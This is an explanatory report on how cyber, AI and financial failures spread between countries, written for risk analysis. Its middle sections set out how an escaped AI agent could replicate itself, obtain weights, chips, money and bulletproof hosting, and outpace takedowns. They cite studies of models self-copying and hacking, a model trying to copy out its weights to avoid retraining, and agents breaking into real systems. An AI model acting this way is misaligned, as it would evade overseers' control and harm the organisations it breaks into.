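In a network of 1,000 computers with exactly 4 links each, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 990 of the computers instead have 3 links each and the other 10 are hubs with 103 each, the average is still 4, but the average of the squares rises from 16 to 115, and the threshold drops to 4/115, or about 0.035. An infection can then survive while spreading at about a seventh of the speed it needed before.

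The number of links is squared because a computer with 100 links has 100 ways to catch the infection and then 100 ways to pass it on. In networks where a few members have very many links, as on the internet, ⟨k²⟩ keeps rising as the network grows, and in an infinitely large network the threshold would be zero. Real networks are finite, so the threshold is very low but not zero, and an infection just above it may affect only a tiny share of computers. This matched the data Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined on real viruses, which lingered for months after antivirus companies had released a remedy but rarely infected many machines at once.

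The theory fits some of the incidents better than others. WannaCry picked internet addresses at random, so it did not need hubs. NotPetya needed one, because it spread out of Ukraine through a company with offices in a hundred countries. SolarWinds was itself a hub, since its updates went to nearly 18,000 customers.

A country's own R is therefore separate from its position in the network. A badly protected country with few links may have a large outbreak that hardly anyone elsewhere notices. But if one of its infections reaches a hub, which is likely to be in a rich country, further spread depends on the hub's connections.

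### One faulty model, many failures

The CrowdStrike outage took down airports and hospitals across the world within hours. The machines crashed because they had all received the same faulty update from CrowdStrike, although on a map the outage looked like contagion. The same machines would have crashed even if every customer had cut its links with every other customer that morning, whereas cutting those links would have stopped WannaCry, a worm, from spreading between organizations.

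A flaw in a widely used AI model would behave like the CrowdStrike update. If a thousand hospitals used the same model to check prescriptions, and a new version misread one kind of dosage, all thousand could start making the same mistake on the day of the update.

Suppose each of a thousand hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and all thousand fail in the remaining year. The average is ten a year in both cases, but neighbouring hospitals can take in patients when ten fail, not when all of them do. When the risk comes from a shared flaw, a long period without failures is also poor evidence of safety.

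A government can protect its country from a worm by cutting connections or fixing machines before the worm arrives. Neither helps much against a fault already in every copy of a product. Users need to go back to the previous version or switch to another supplier's product. So a country's exposure to such a fault depends mostly on which products it uses. Few Chinese companies used CrowdStrike, and China mostly escaped the outage.

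Withdrawing a faulty AI model could be easier than repairing the CrowdStrike damage. Many organisations use models that run on the developer's servers, so the developer can restore an older version for all of them without anyone visiting a crashed machine. But the fault could be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a model that gives slightly bad advice may seem to work normally for months, as the tampered SolarWinds software did.

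Few real failures would be as uniform as the hospital example, because organisations give the same model different instructions and permissions. A flaw that is harmless in a chatbot may be disastrous in an agent that can move money. Shared causes and contagion can also combine. A flaw might let agents in many places escape at once, and each could then spread the damage through its own connections.

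### How an AI agent differs from a worm

An agent that had escaped control could use the same routes as NotPetya and the SolarWinds intruders, including stolen passwords, company networks and trusted updates. Because computers are so alike, a method that works against one company's cloud service will often work against many others.

The greatest difference is that an agent can change its method. WannaCry's R fell as people installed the Windows fix, and the worm couldn't switch to another flaw. An agent that found the flaw closed could look for another, which might bring its R back above 1. It also wouldn't have a kill switch for someone like Hutchins to find unless its developer had put one in its code.

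The firewall attack that Dream described suggests how much adapting an attack to its target helps. According to Greig, the attackers began with about 19,000 firewalls and kept those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They narrowed the list to 240 that matched their tools and got into 24. They had tailored the PHP attack to that make of firewall and combined it with a second flaw. Their success rate of one in ten is far higher than the two successes in 209,276 attempts that GreyNoise reported, even allowing for the thousands of attempts that one attacker may make on the same machine. But the attack reached far fewer machines than WannaCry, which hit 200,000 computers.

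This is only indirect evidence about AI agents. Dream found signs of several AI tools, including Claude Code and DeepSeek, but attributes the campaign to people. Those people also chose to target rich places. An agent pursuing its own task might have no such preference and might break into whatever was easiest.

Computing power limits an AI agent much more than it limits a worm. The WannaCry worm was less than 4 megabytes and could run on an ordinary office computer. A large open-weight model may take up 500 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as much, and needs a server with several specialised chips. Copying the model at 100 megabits per second would take about 11 hours.

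R for copies of the model could therefore be low even if the agent were excellent at breaking into computers. Suppose each copy gets into 200 computers, and one in a thousand of these is powerful enough to run the model. Each copy then produces 0.2 new ones on average, and the copying soon stops. If the agent used a smaller model that could run on one in fifty computers, and that model were just as good at hacking, each copy would produce four new ones. At present, smaller models are generally worse at hacking.

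But an agent can do harm abroad without copying itself, by staying on one server and breaking into computers elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face worked this way, and it faded when many of the agents' runs at OpenAI ended. Once defenders find the server, such an agent is easier to stop than a worm, because switching off the server stops the agent everywhere.

They would lose that advantage if the agent wrote an ordinary worm and released it. The worm would need no more computing power than WannaCry did, and it would keep spreading after someone shut down the agent that made it. Claude Mythos 5 did part of this in Anthropic's tests when it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, although Anthropic did not report that the software copied itself.

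## Could an AI system that escaped in one country keep running in another?

The models behind the attack on Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers. To keep running after its developer decided to stop it, an AI system would need a copy of a model's weights, hardware to run them on, money to pay for the hardware or stolen access to it, and a host that doesn't shut the system down.

METR described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, argues that shutting down servers would no longer work once a system could copy itself reliably. Copies that earned more money or hid better would crowd out the others, and people might never regain control.

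Shutting down a server would still end the copy running on it, though. What matters is whether new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this condition as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the two rates are those at which copies reproduce and at which defenders remove them. If each copy produces a new one every 20 days on average and defenders remove each copy after 10 days, a copy leaves only half a successor. Its reproduction number is 0.5, and the population dies out. If defenders take 40 days, the number is 2 and the population grows.

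### Can a model copy itself?

In 2025 much of the evidence came from RepliBench, a set of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute of the separate skills an AI would need to replicate. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute thought the models would probably fail in real conditions.

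RepliBench was better at ruling out replication than at showing it was possible. UK AISI explained that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them might still fail to combine them. Uuk and colleagues compared RepliBench with another 2025 study, which had more positive results, and called the evidence speculative and conflicting. Neither study showed a system that kept replicating without human help despite realistic obstacles.

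Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, published a stronger result in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models broke into a test server and left a working copy of an open-weight model running there. The success rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Success rate |
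|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | An open-weight Qwen model | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | An open-weight Qwen model | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | An open-weight Qwen model | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | An open-weight Qwen model | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | An open-weight Qwen model | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | An open-weight Qwen model | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |
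| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

Refusals greatly lower some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only about 15% of all runs, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6.

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights. If Opus 4.6 left a system running in the real world, that system would be a weaker Qwen model with the same instructions.

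Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. However, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps are independent, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries, although a real system could try many times.

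The test servers were easy targets, each with a single simple flaw and no defences. The models had to find the flaw themselves, but the researchers told them which server to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected even moderate monitoring to make the results look much less alarming. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks we are fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

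The attack on Hugging Face two months later weakens O'Reilly's objection. OpenAI's agents got into a real company's systems and stayed there for days, so the strongest models can evidently do the hacking. But those agents did not have to set up a model on a stolen server and keep it running, which remains untested against real defences.

There is also little sign that models try to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (August 2026) found no confirmed case of an AI system resisting shutdown or copying itself outside controlled research.

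A person could supply the motive, though. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. If a criminal released a self-copying agent and then lost track of it, the result would be a loss of control even if the model wasn't trying to survive.

Some developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. These changes are weak evidence against METR's concern, since models' measured ability to replicate rose steeply over the same period.

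### Weights and chips

The weights are the easiest requirement to meet if the model is open-weight, because anyone with an internet connection can download them, whether local oversight is weak or strong. The weights of the leading closed models exist only on computers that their developers own or rent, mostly in the United States, so an AI system would have to steal them there. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its research systems in July. But the theft would be a failure in a strong jurisdiction, and a weak one could matter only later, as a place to run the stolen copy.

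An agent might also keep running without a copy of the weights. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signals in the Noise* that it could buy access to a model from commercial providers, which it can currently do under a pseudonym. It would then need to host only a small control program, which almost any cheap server could run. But the provider could close the account. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, think the most reliable place to detect an escaped system is in traffic to the few companies that run frontier models.

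An agent avoiding those companies would need its own chips. Air and colleagues ran the larger Qwen model on two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and Qwen3.6-27B on a single older A100. Few servers on the internet have similar chips. Air and colleagues think that finding such a server that is both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

Countries with weak oversight generally have the fewest such servers, so an agent looking for chips to steal would find most of them in rich countries. It would benefit from carelessness, such as a start-up renting a powerful machine for a project and forgetting to turn it off.

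### Money

A system that pays its own costs has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so the blogging agent might barely have earned enough to run Qwen3.6-27B on one. The two H100s needed for the larger model would have cost $5 to $8 an hour.

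In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw unreliable work as a major barrier to an AI system funding itself. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The best agent had completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index doesn't measure whether an agent can find clients or make a profit, but doing the work is a much smaller obstacle now. Fable is a closed model, however, so an escaped open-weight system would probably earn less.

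An escaped AI system could get paid most easily in cryptocurrency, because a wallet needs no bank and works the same way in every country. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that we should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services, including computing power.

Spending the money may be harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. Weak oversight helps an escaped system if it lets sellers skip those checks. But stolen credentials also avoid the checks, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack found working ones on the open internet. The most useful credentials belong to customers with large cloud accounts, who are mostly in rich countries too.

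### Hosts that ignore complaints

An escaped system would also need a host that won't disconnect it. Criminals already use "bulletproof" hosts, companies that rent out servers or other internet services and avoid disconnecting customers who use them for crime. Such a company might ignore complaints from victims or warn a customer that the police are asking questions.

According to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*, early bulletproof hosting companies kept physical servers in places with weak cybercrime laws, whereas criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers from cloud companies. The common assumption that the hosting companies operate from lawless states is closer to the early model. The security company ZeroFox still considers it likely that most are in countries such as Russia and China, which don't respond to Western takedown requests.

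The best evidence against the assumption comes from Spamhaus, which tracks internet abuse and publishes lists of addresses to block. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) describes two bulletproof hosts with servers in the Netherlands. One owned its building, hardware and network connections. After a raid in 2020, it removed most of the malware and phishing from its network, and since then it seems to have allowed only less threatening abuse, such as pirated films.

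The other Dutch host, now defunct, split its business among several companies. An American shell company with anonymous directors was its public face, a Dutch data centre housed the servers, and several brokers leased it internet addresses. When someone complains about a host like this, the data centre blames its customer, who blames the owner of the server, who knows only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet.

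Most of the active bulletproof hosts that Spamhaus tracks now work in this second way. The change has been especially strong among hosts based in Western countries, where police pressure makes it risky to own a building. The older kind survives mainly where law enforcement is less effective, especially in Russia. Arnold (2026) reports in *Bulletproof Hosting* that hosts have also shifted their shell companies from traditional choices such as Belize, Panama and the Seychelles to Britain and certain American states, because a company there attracts less suspicion. This fits the experiment in which firms in Delaware were more willing than those in tax havens to set up an untraceable company.

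Spamhaus doesn't give a count by country, so ZeroFox may still be right about where most hosts are. But bulletproof hosts can also survive in strong jurisdictions by delaying a shutdown, though in Russia they may not face one at all.

A delay could be enough for a self-copying system to keep running. Each copy in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so a complaint that took a week to pass between four companies would arrive far too late to stop the next copy.

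Governments have tried sanctions against hosts they can't reach. On 19 November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned the Russian hosts Media Land and ML Cloud and two of their key staff, according to Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia jointly sanction Russian cybercrime service providers*. The Associated Press's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the American sanctions covered three of Media Land's leaders, including its general director, Aleksandr Volosovik, known online as "Yalishanda".

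The United States and Britain also sanctioned Hypercore, which The Record describes as a front for another bulletproof host, Aeza Group. Gridinsoft's *Media Land Sanctioned*, which relays the US Treasury's account, says that Aeza responded to earlier sanctions by creating Hypercore in Britain, one of the countries that later sanctioned it, and by setting up front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

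Sanctions make it harder for a host to receive money, but they don't switch off its servers. Spamhaus prefers to pressure the suppliers that such hosts can't easily replace, mainly address brokers and network carriers. It adds a supplier's own addresses to its blocklist until the supplier drops the host. Arnold says even the most stubborn suppliers eventually give in, though that is Spamhaus's judgement of its own method.

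Bulletproof hosts may also be less useful to an AI system than to a criminal. Sending spam or controlling infected computers takes little computing power, so these companies have had little need for expensive AI chips. They could easily run an agent's control program, but the model itself might have to run elsewhere.

### Is one country enough?

One view is that an escaped system could keep running if even one state is unwilling or unable to shut it down. Qu and colleagues argue that central control by governments and cloud companies "affects prevalence, not existence", because copies can spread across providers and countries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that once copies are running in the open, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

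The opposing view is that large models need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which limits them to visible data centres in a few countries. Whether this would expose an escaped system depends on how many copies are running. A server with two H100s draws roughly 2 kilowatts, about as much as a kettle, so nobody would find it from its electricity use. A thousand such servers would need about 2 megawatts, and a million would need about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, which no government could overlook.

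Dependence on foreign suppliers would also limit an escaped system's growth more than its survival. American companies design most advanced AI chips and Taiwanese factories make most of them, so a state that sheltered the system could lose its supply of new chips, but the chips it already had would work for years.

The two views are therefore compatible. Suppose one country never removes copies and has enough chips to run 50, each of which sends a copy abroad every 20 days. Each copy abroad also makes another every 20 days, and defenders there remove copies after 10 days on average. About 50 copies will then be running abroad at any time. If the defenders cut the removal time to one day, the number abroad falls to fewer than three, but it won't stay at zero as long as copies keep arriving from the first country.

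A haven for an escaped AI system would need plenty of chips and a government that left the system alone, and few places have both. The states least able to find a rogue system mostly have few chips for it to use. A state with many chips might refuse to help foreign police, but it would have less reason to protect an AI system that nobody controlled than a criminal who harmed only foreigners. The system could harm that state too, just as the NotPetya malware, which was made by Russians, also hit Russian companies.

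Smaller and cheaper models weaken the argument from scarce chips. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter as many parameters as the larger Qwen model, yet it succeeded more often and matched GPT-5.4. Air and colleagues note that it can run on high-end consumer hardware. Open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. If the same gap applies to replication, open-weight models should have matched Opus 4.6's 81% between June and October 2026.

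A system that could run on a gaming computer would not need a data centre or a bulletproof host. It would also be harder to detect, because a model that runs entirely on local hardware sends no traffic to the companies that Bollinger and colleagues want to monitor. The computer's owner might notice the fan noise or a higher electricity bill, and that copy of the system would stop whenever someone turned the computer off. But there are millions of such computers, most of them in countries with strong institutions, and no government routinely checks what they run.

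## What do financial crises teach, and could an AI failure travel through finance?

Economists have spent decades working out how trouble in one country's banks and markets reaches other countries. They can use daily stock prices to see where a crisis spread and where it stopped, and nobody has data nearly as good on AI failures. Finance could also carry the effects of an AI failure to countries that no runaway agent enters. Banks and investors rely on AI more each year and have lent huge sums to the companies that build it, so a failure in one place could cost people money in many others.

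### Crises that reached a financial centre

Kaminsky and Reinhart (2008), in *The center and the periphery*, examined 35 stock markets from January 1997 to August 1999, a period that included crises in Thailand, Russia and Brazil. They asked whether these crises spread differently when they also shook a major financial centre. They paired Thailand with Japan, Russia with Germany and Brazil with the United States.

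A day counted as turmoil if a country's stock market return was among the lowest 5% or the highest 5% of its daily returns over the whole period. A fall of 1.8% was therefore enough in the United States, but in Indonesia it took a fall of almost 4%. Most of the episodes that reached at least half the world's markets were crashes rather than sharp rises.

The study has two measures of spread. For the looser one, Kaminsky and Reinhart asked whether, say, Argentina's market behaved unusually on days of turmoil in the United States. They compared Argentina's returns on those days with its returns on all other days, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This finds the largest gap between two distributions,

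D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) is the share of American turmoil days on which Argentina's return was x or lower, and F₂(x) is the same share for the other days. If D was too large to put down to chance (at the 5% level), they counted Argentina as affected. It was. Over the whole period, nine in ten of Argentina's daily returns lay between a loss of 4.3% and a gain of 3.4%, but on days of American turmoil the range was roughly twice as wide.

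The stricter measure requires extreme returns in both countries at the same time, adjusted for time zones. Kaminsky and Reinhart called the spread high when at least half the countries had extreme returns together.

By the looser measure, turmoil in Brazil affected 76% of countries when the American market was also in turmoil. When it wasn't, turmoil in Brazil affected 24% of countries, all in Latin America. By the stricter measure, the chance of a high spread was 57% when Brazil and the United States were both in turmoil. For Russia, the chance was about 50% when Germany was also in turmoil and 2% when Russia was alone. The worst day was 27 August 1998, when an auction of Russian government debt failed and 74% of the markets collapsed together. Shares in German banks that had lent heavily to Russia had plunged six days earlier.

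Thailand fits this pattern less well. Its turmoil spread only within Asia even when Japan was in turmoil too, and it didn't spread at all when Japan was calm. The Asian crisis went global for a few days in late October 1997, after Hong Kong's market collapsed and the American market crashed on 27 October. Kaminsky and Reinhart take this as further evidence that a crisis has to hit a centre before it can spread globally. But by their own chronology, the Hong Kong collapse had already set off selling in Europe and Latin America on 23 October, before the American crash. Hong Kong, which they class as one of the Asian markets, may itself have acted as a centre.

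A more basic difficulty is that when Brazil and the United States are in turmoil on the same day, either country may have caused the other's turmoil, or some other event may have caused both. When Kaminsky and Reinhart ignored what was happening in Brazil, they found that American turmoil affected 56% of countries, so a good part of the 76% probably has little to do with Brazil. To help identify causes, they searched newspapers for the events that had moved the markets. In a quarter of the episodes of high worldwide spread, the main news was financial weakness outside the centres. So a crisis can start in the periphery and spread worldwide, but more of these episodes started with financial trouble in a centre.

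In *Financial turmoil*, Kaminsky and Reinhart also discuss a crisis that hardly spread. Ecuador's currency, banks and government finances all collapsed in 1999, and it defaulted on its foreign debt. By then investors in the financial centres had largely prepared for it, and world markets barely moved. Ecuador's collapse was far worse for its own people than a 1.8% fall in New York is for Americans, but the severity of a crisis at home is a poor guide to how far it will spread. A hub in a computer network affects how far a failure spreads in much the same way as a financial centre does.

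### A surge, a surprise and a shared lender

Investors in financial centres lose money abroad all the time, so a crisis reaching a centre does not fully explain why it spreads. In *The Unholy Trinity of Financial Contagion*, Kaminsky, Reinhart and Vegh (2003) compared crises that spread within hours or days with others of similar size that did not, and found that the fast-spreading ones had three things in common. Capital had poured into the region beforehand, the crisis took investors by surprise, and the affected countries shared a lender or investor operating largely on borrowed money.

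Borrowed money matters because it forces people to sell. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $90 million, so it holds $100 million of assets. If those assets lose 5% of their value, the fund has $95 million of assets and still owes $90 million, so only $5 million is its own. To get back to borrowing nine dollars for each of its own, it has to cut its holdings to $50 million by selling nearly half of them. It will probably sell sound assets rather than the ones that have just collapsed, since nobody will pay a decent price for those. So a default in Russia can push down share prices in Brazil.

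That is roughly what happened in 1998. Brazil sent only 0.2% of its exports to Russia, yet Brazilian shares fell by more than 20% in the weeks after Russia defaulted, and the extra interest Brazil had to pay on its debt doubled. In Thailand's case, the shared lenders were banks. Thailand accounted for 26% of Japanese banks' lending to emerging markets, and those banks cut credit across the region when it let its currency fall in July 1997.

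| Crisis | Money beforehand | Warning | What happened abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, July 1997 | Bank lending to the region grew 25% a year from 1994 | Credit rating unchanged for a year | Currencies across East Asia collapsed within months |
| Russia, August 1998 | Bank lending to the region grew 14% a year | First downgrade five days before the default | Markets fell in Latin America, Hong Kong and elsewhere |
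| Brazil, January 1999 | Flows had slumped after the Russian crisis | Downgrades and rising borrowing costs | Argentine shares rose 12% in a week |
| Turkey, February 2001 | Flows still low | Downgrades well before the crisis | Little immediate effect |
| Argentina, December 2001 | Flows still low | Five downgrades, starting 14 months earlier | Little at first, then a bank run in Uruguay |

In the last three cases the shared lenders were also less indebted than in the first two. Brazil bought 30% of Argentina's exports, so the rise in Argentine shares is hard to explain if crises spread through trade.

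Brazil's case is less clear-cut than it looks here. In Kaminsky and Reinhart's chronology, markets around the world fell on 13 January 1999, the day of the devaluation, and then recovered. A crisis can apparently spread for a day and then stop, and whether that counts as contagion depends on how contagion is defined.

Kaminsky and colleagues reserve the word "contagion" for crises that spread fast, but slower ones can also do serious harm. Investors in New York had seen Argentina's default coming for a year and were fine, but Uruguay was badly hurt. Argentine families and firms kept dollars in Uruguayan banks because they thought them safer. When Argentina froze bank deposits in December 2001, they started drawing on their Uruguayan accounts, and the withdrawals grew into a run.

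Five fast-spreading crises and a handful that did not spread are too few to show how much each of the three conditions contributed. The conditions also tend to occur together, since the lenders a crisis surprises are usually those who had been lending heavily to the region. As with cyber incidents, the famous cases are the ones that spread, but Kaminsky and colleagues point out that crises that do not spread are far more numerous.

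### The crisis that began at the centre

The 2008 financial crisis started in the United States, the world's largest financial centre. American banks had bundled risky mortgages into securities and sold them around the world, often with the highest credit rating. House prices fell, the securities lost value, and on 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Iceland's three biggest banks collapsed within a month. World output shrank in 2009 for the first time since the Second World War.

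All three conditions were present. Foreign investors had put large sums into American mortgages, credit ratings had reassured investors, and the banks that held the securities had borrowed heavily.

The United States also had more financial regulators, with more expertise, than almost any other country. They could examine the banks, but they either didn't look in the right places or didn't act on what they saw. If AI failures resemble financial ones, the 2008 crisis supports the claim that local failures can spread but counts against the claim that they start in the weakest jurisdictions, because in most weak and small countries the crisis came from abroad.

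### Four banks

Links between banks can spread a loss, but they can also make it harmless by dividing it among the banks. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed this in *Financial Contagion* (2000), using a model of four regions whose banks hold deposits with each other. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that links which make small losses harmless spread a loss when it is large enough.

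For example, suppose four banks each have capital of 5, the amount a bank can lose before it fails. One goes bankrupt and can't repay what it owes the others. If it owes all three equally and their losses total 12, each loses 4 and survives. If the losses total 18, each loses 6 and fails.

If the banks instead lend to each other only in pairs, the failed bank's partner takes the whole loss and fails whether the loss is 12 or 18. The other pair is unaffected.

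Allen and Gale also considered a ring, in which each bank owes money only to the next one. If a loss of 12 reaches the first neighbour, that bank absorbs 5, fails, and passes on 7. The second absorbs 5, fails, and passes on 2, which the third can bear.

| Who lends to whom | Other banks that fail after a loss of 12 | Other banks that fail after a loss of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank to every other | 0 | 3 |
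| In pairs | 1 | 1 |
| In a ring | 2 | 3 |

The fully linked system is safest for losses up to 15, which the other three banks can absorb because each has capital of 5. Above 15, it does no better than the ring, and the pairs are safer. More banks would raise the threshold. Eleven fully linked banks could absorb a loss of up to 50 without another failure, but a loss of 60 would cause all ten remaining banks to fail.

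A densely linked system will therefore withstand many small shocks, but a long period without trouble is poor evidence that it is safe, as with the thousand hospitals that all used one AI model.

The model leaves out a great deal. Real banks differ in size, and a failing bank may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers the value of assets held by banks that never lent to it. Depositors may also panic. These effects can make the real threshold much lower than the calculated one.

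### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Money can also leave a country by fraud. The best-known case of a weak member in a shared payment network is the February 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank.

Banks send each other payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network that connects more than 11,000 institutions. A bank that receives an order can check which institution sent it but can't easily check whether the person who sent it was authorized, so every member relies on the others to guard their own terminals.

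Hackers, whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea, had been inside Bangladesh Bank's network for some time. Reuters reported that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 network switches. On the evening of Thursday 4 February, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, the hackers began sending the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to move $951 million of Bangladesh's reserves. They had tampered with the software that printed a record of each order, so staff in Dhaka didn't see the confirmations.

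The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, but the money got stuck when a bank along the route asked about the recipient's name, in which the thieves had misspelt "foundation". The other $81 million reached accounts at a bank in Metro Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not cover at the time. The Fed blocked the remaining 30 orders, partly by luck. The Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and staff looked more closely because a shipping company under American sanctions was also called Jupiter.

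The theft fits the worry about weak jurisdictions quite well in one respect. The thieves reached dollars in New York through a poorly defended institution in a poor country. An AI agent with access to the same terminal could have sent the same orders, perhaps without misspelling "foundation" as the thieves did.

But the stolen money belonged to Bangladesh, no other central bank lost its reserves, and banks kept accepting each other's orders. Control of Bangladesh's terminal gave the thieves access only to Bangladesh's account, so they could take at most what the country kept in New York. Thieves used similar methods against banks in Ecuador and Vietnam around that time, but those were separate break-ins. The theft shows that a weak member can give attackers a way into a shared network, and that the network can limit what they do once inside.

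To do wider damage, the hackers would have had to control a member with access to other members' money, or send enough false orders to make banks distrust genuine ones. Payments continued, and SWIFT tightened its security requirements afterwards.

### Many agents, similar decisions

AI now links financial firms in ways that did not exist in 2016. For example, many firms may come to rely on the same few models to trade, lend or move money. If those models respond to a piece of news in the same way, the firms using them may all sell at once.

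Something like this happened without modern AI in August 2007, when several hedge funds whose computer models picked similar shares lost heavily in the same week. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one large fund had probably closed its positions in a hurry, which moved prices against the others. The similar models were a shared weakness, and the forced sales spread the losses. In finance, a shared cause can turn into contagion within minutes because each sale changes the price for everyone else.

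According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in November 2026 that AI agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. It would be an unusual kind of loss of control, because each firm could switch off its own agent but nobody would control the agents' combined behaviour.

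Customers can already withdraw money fast enough to endanger a bank without using AI. On one day in March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California took out $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, using ordinary phones and computers.

For now, few financial firms let AI agents act alone. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority got full answers from 105 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of them used agents, mostly to support human decisions, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents making trades or payments within a year.

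JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, the Financial Times reported in November. A Chinese summary of that report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), also describes a Wharton business school simulation in which AI programs that traded with each other ended up manipulating prices without communicating, just by responding to each other's moves. In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are running simulations in which AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market.

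Simulations are about the best evidence available while so few AI agents trade on their own. But their results depend on how the researchers set up the market, and they may leave out the loss limits, cautious managers and lawyers that real firms have.

### The same few suppliers

Dependence on shared suppliers is further along. In the same survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought in, compared with 77% for those they had built. Most firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

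Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Concentration was already high two years earlier, when the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three cloud suppliers' share at 73%. The top three model suppliers had a smaller share, 44%, but that figure is probably out of date because the market has changed so much since.

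Firms in one country reported these figures about themselves, and the sample changes between surveys. That country is rich and has active regulators, so heavy dependence on a few suppliers is not confined to weak jurisdictions.

The British government has begun to treat the largest suppliers as a risk in their own right. The Treasury has designated the British or European arms of Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses as "critical third parties", and financial regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. All four belong to American groups. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so when a bank uses Claude or GPT through one of these clouds, the oversight covers the cloud provider but not the model.

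The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produced with the BIS, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and others, also lists dependence on critical suppliers among the emerging risks to the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, has issued 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, covering testing, model management and incident handling.

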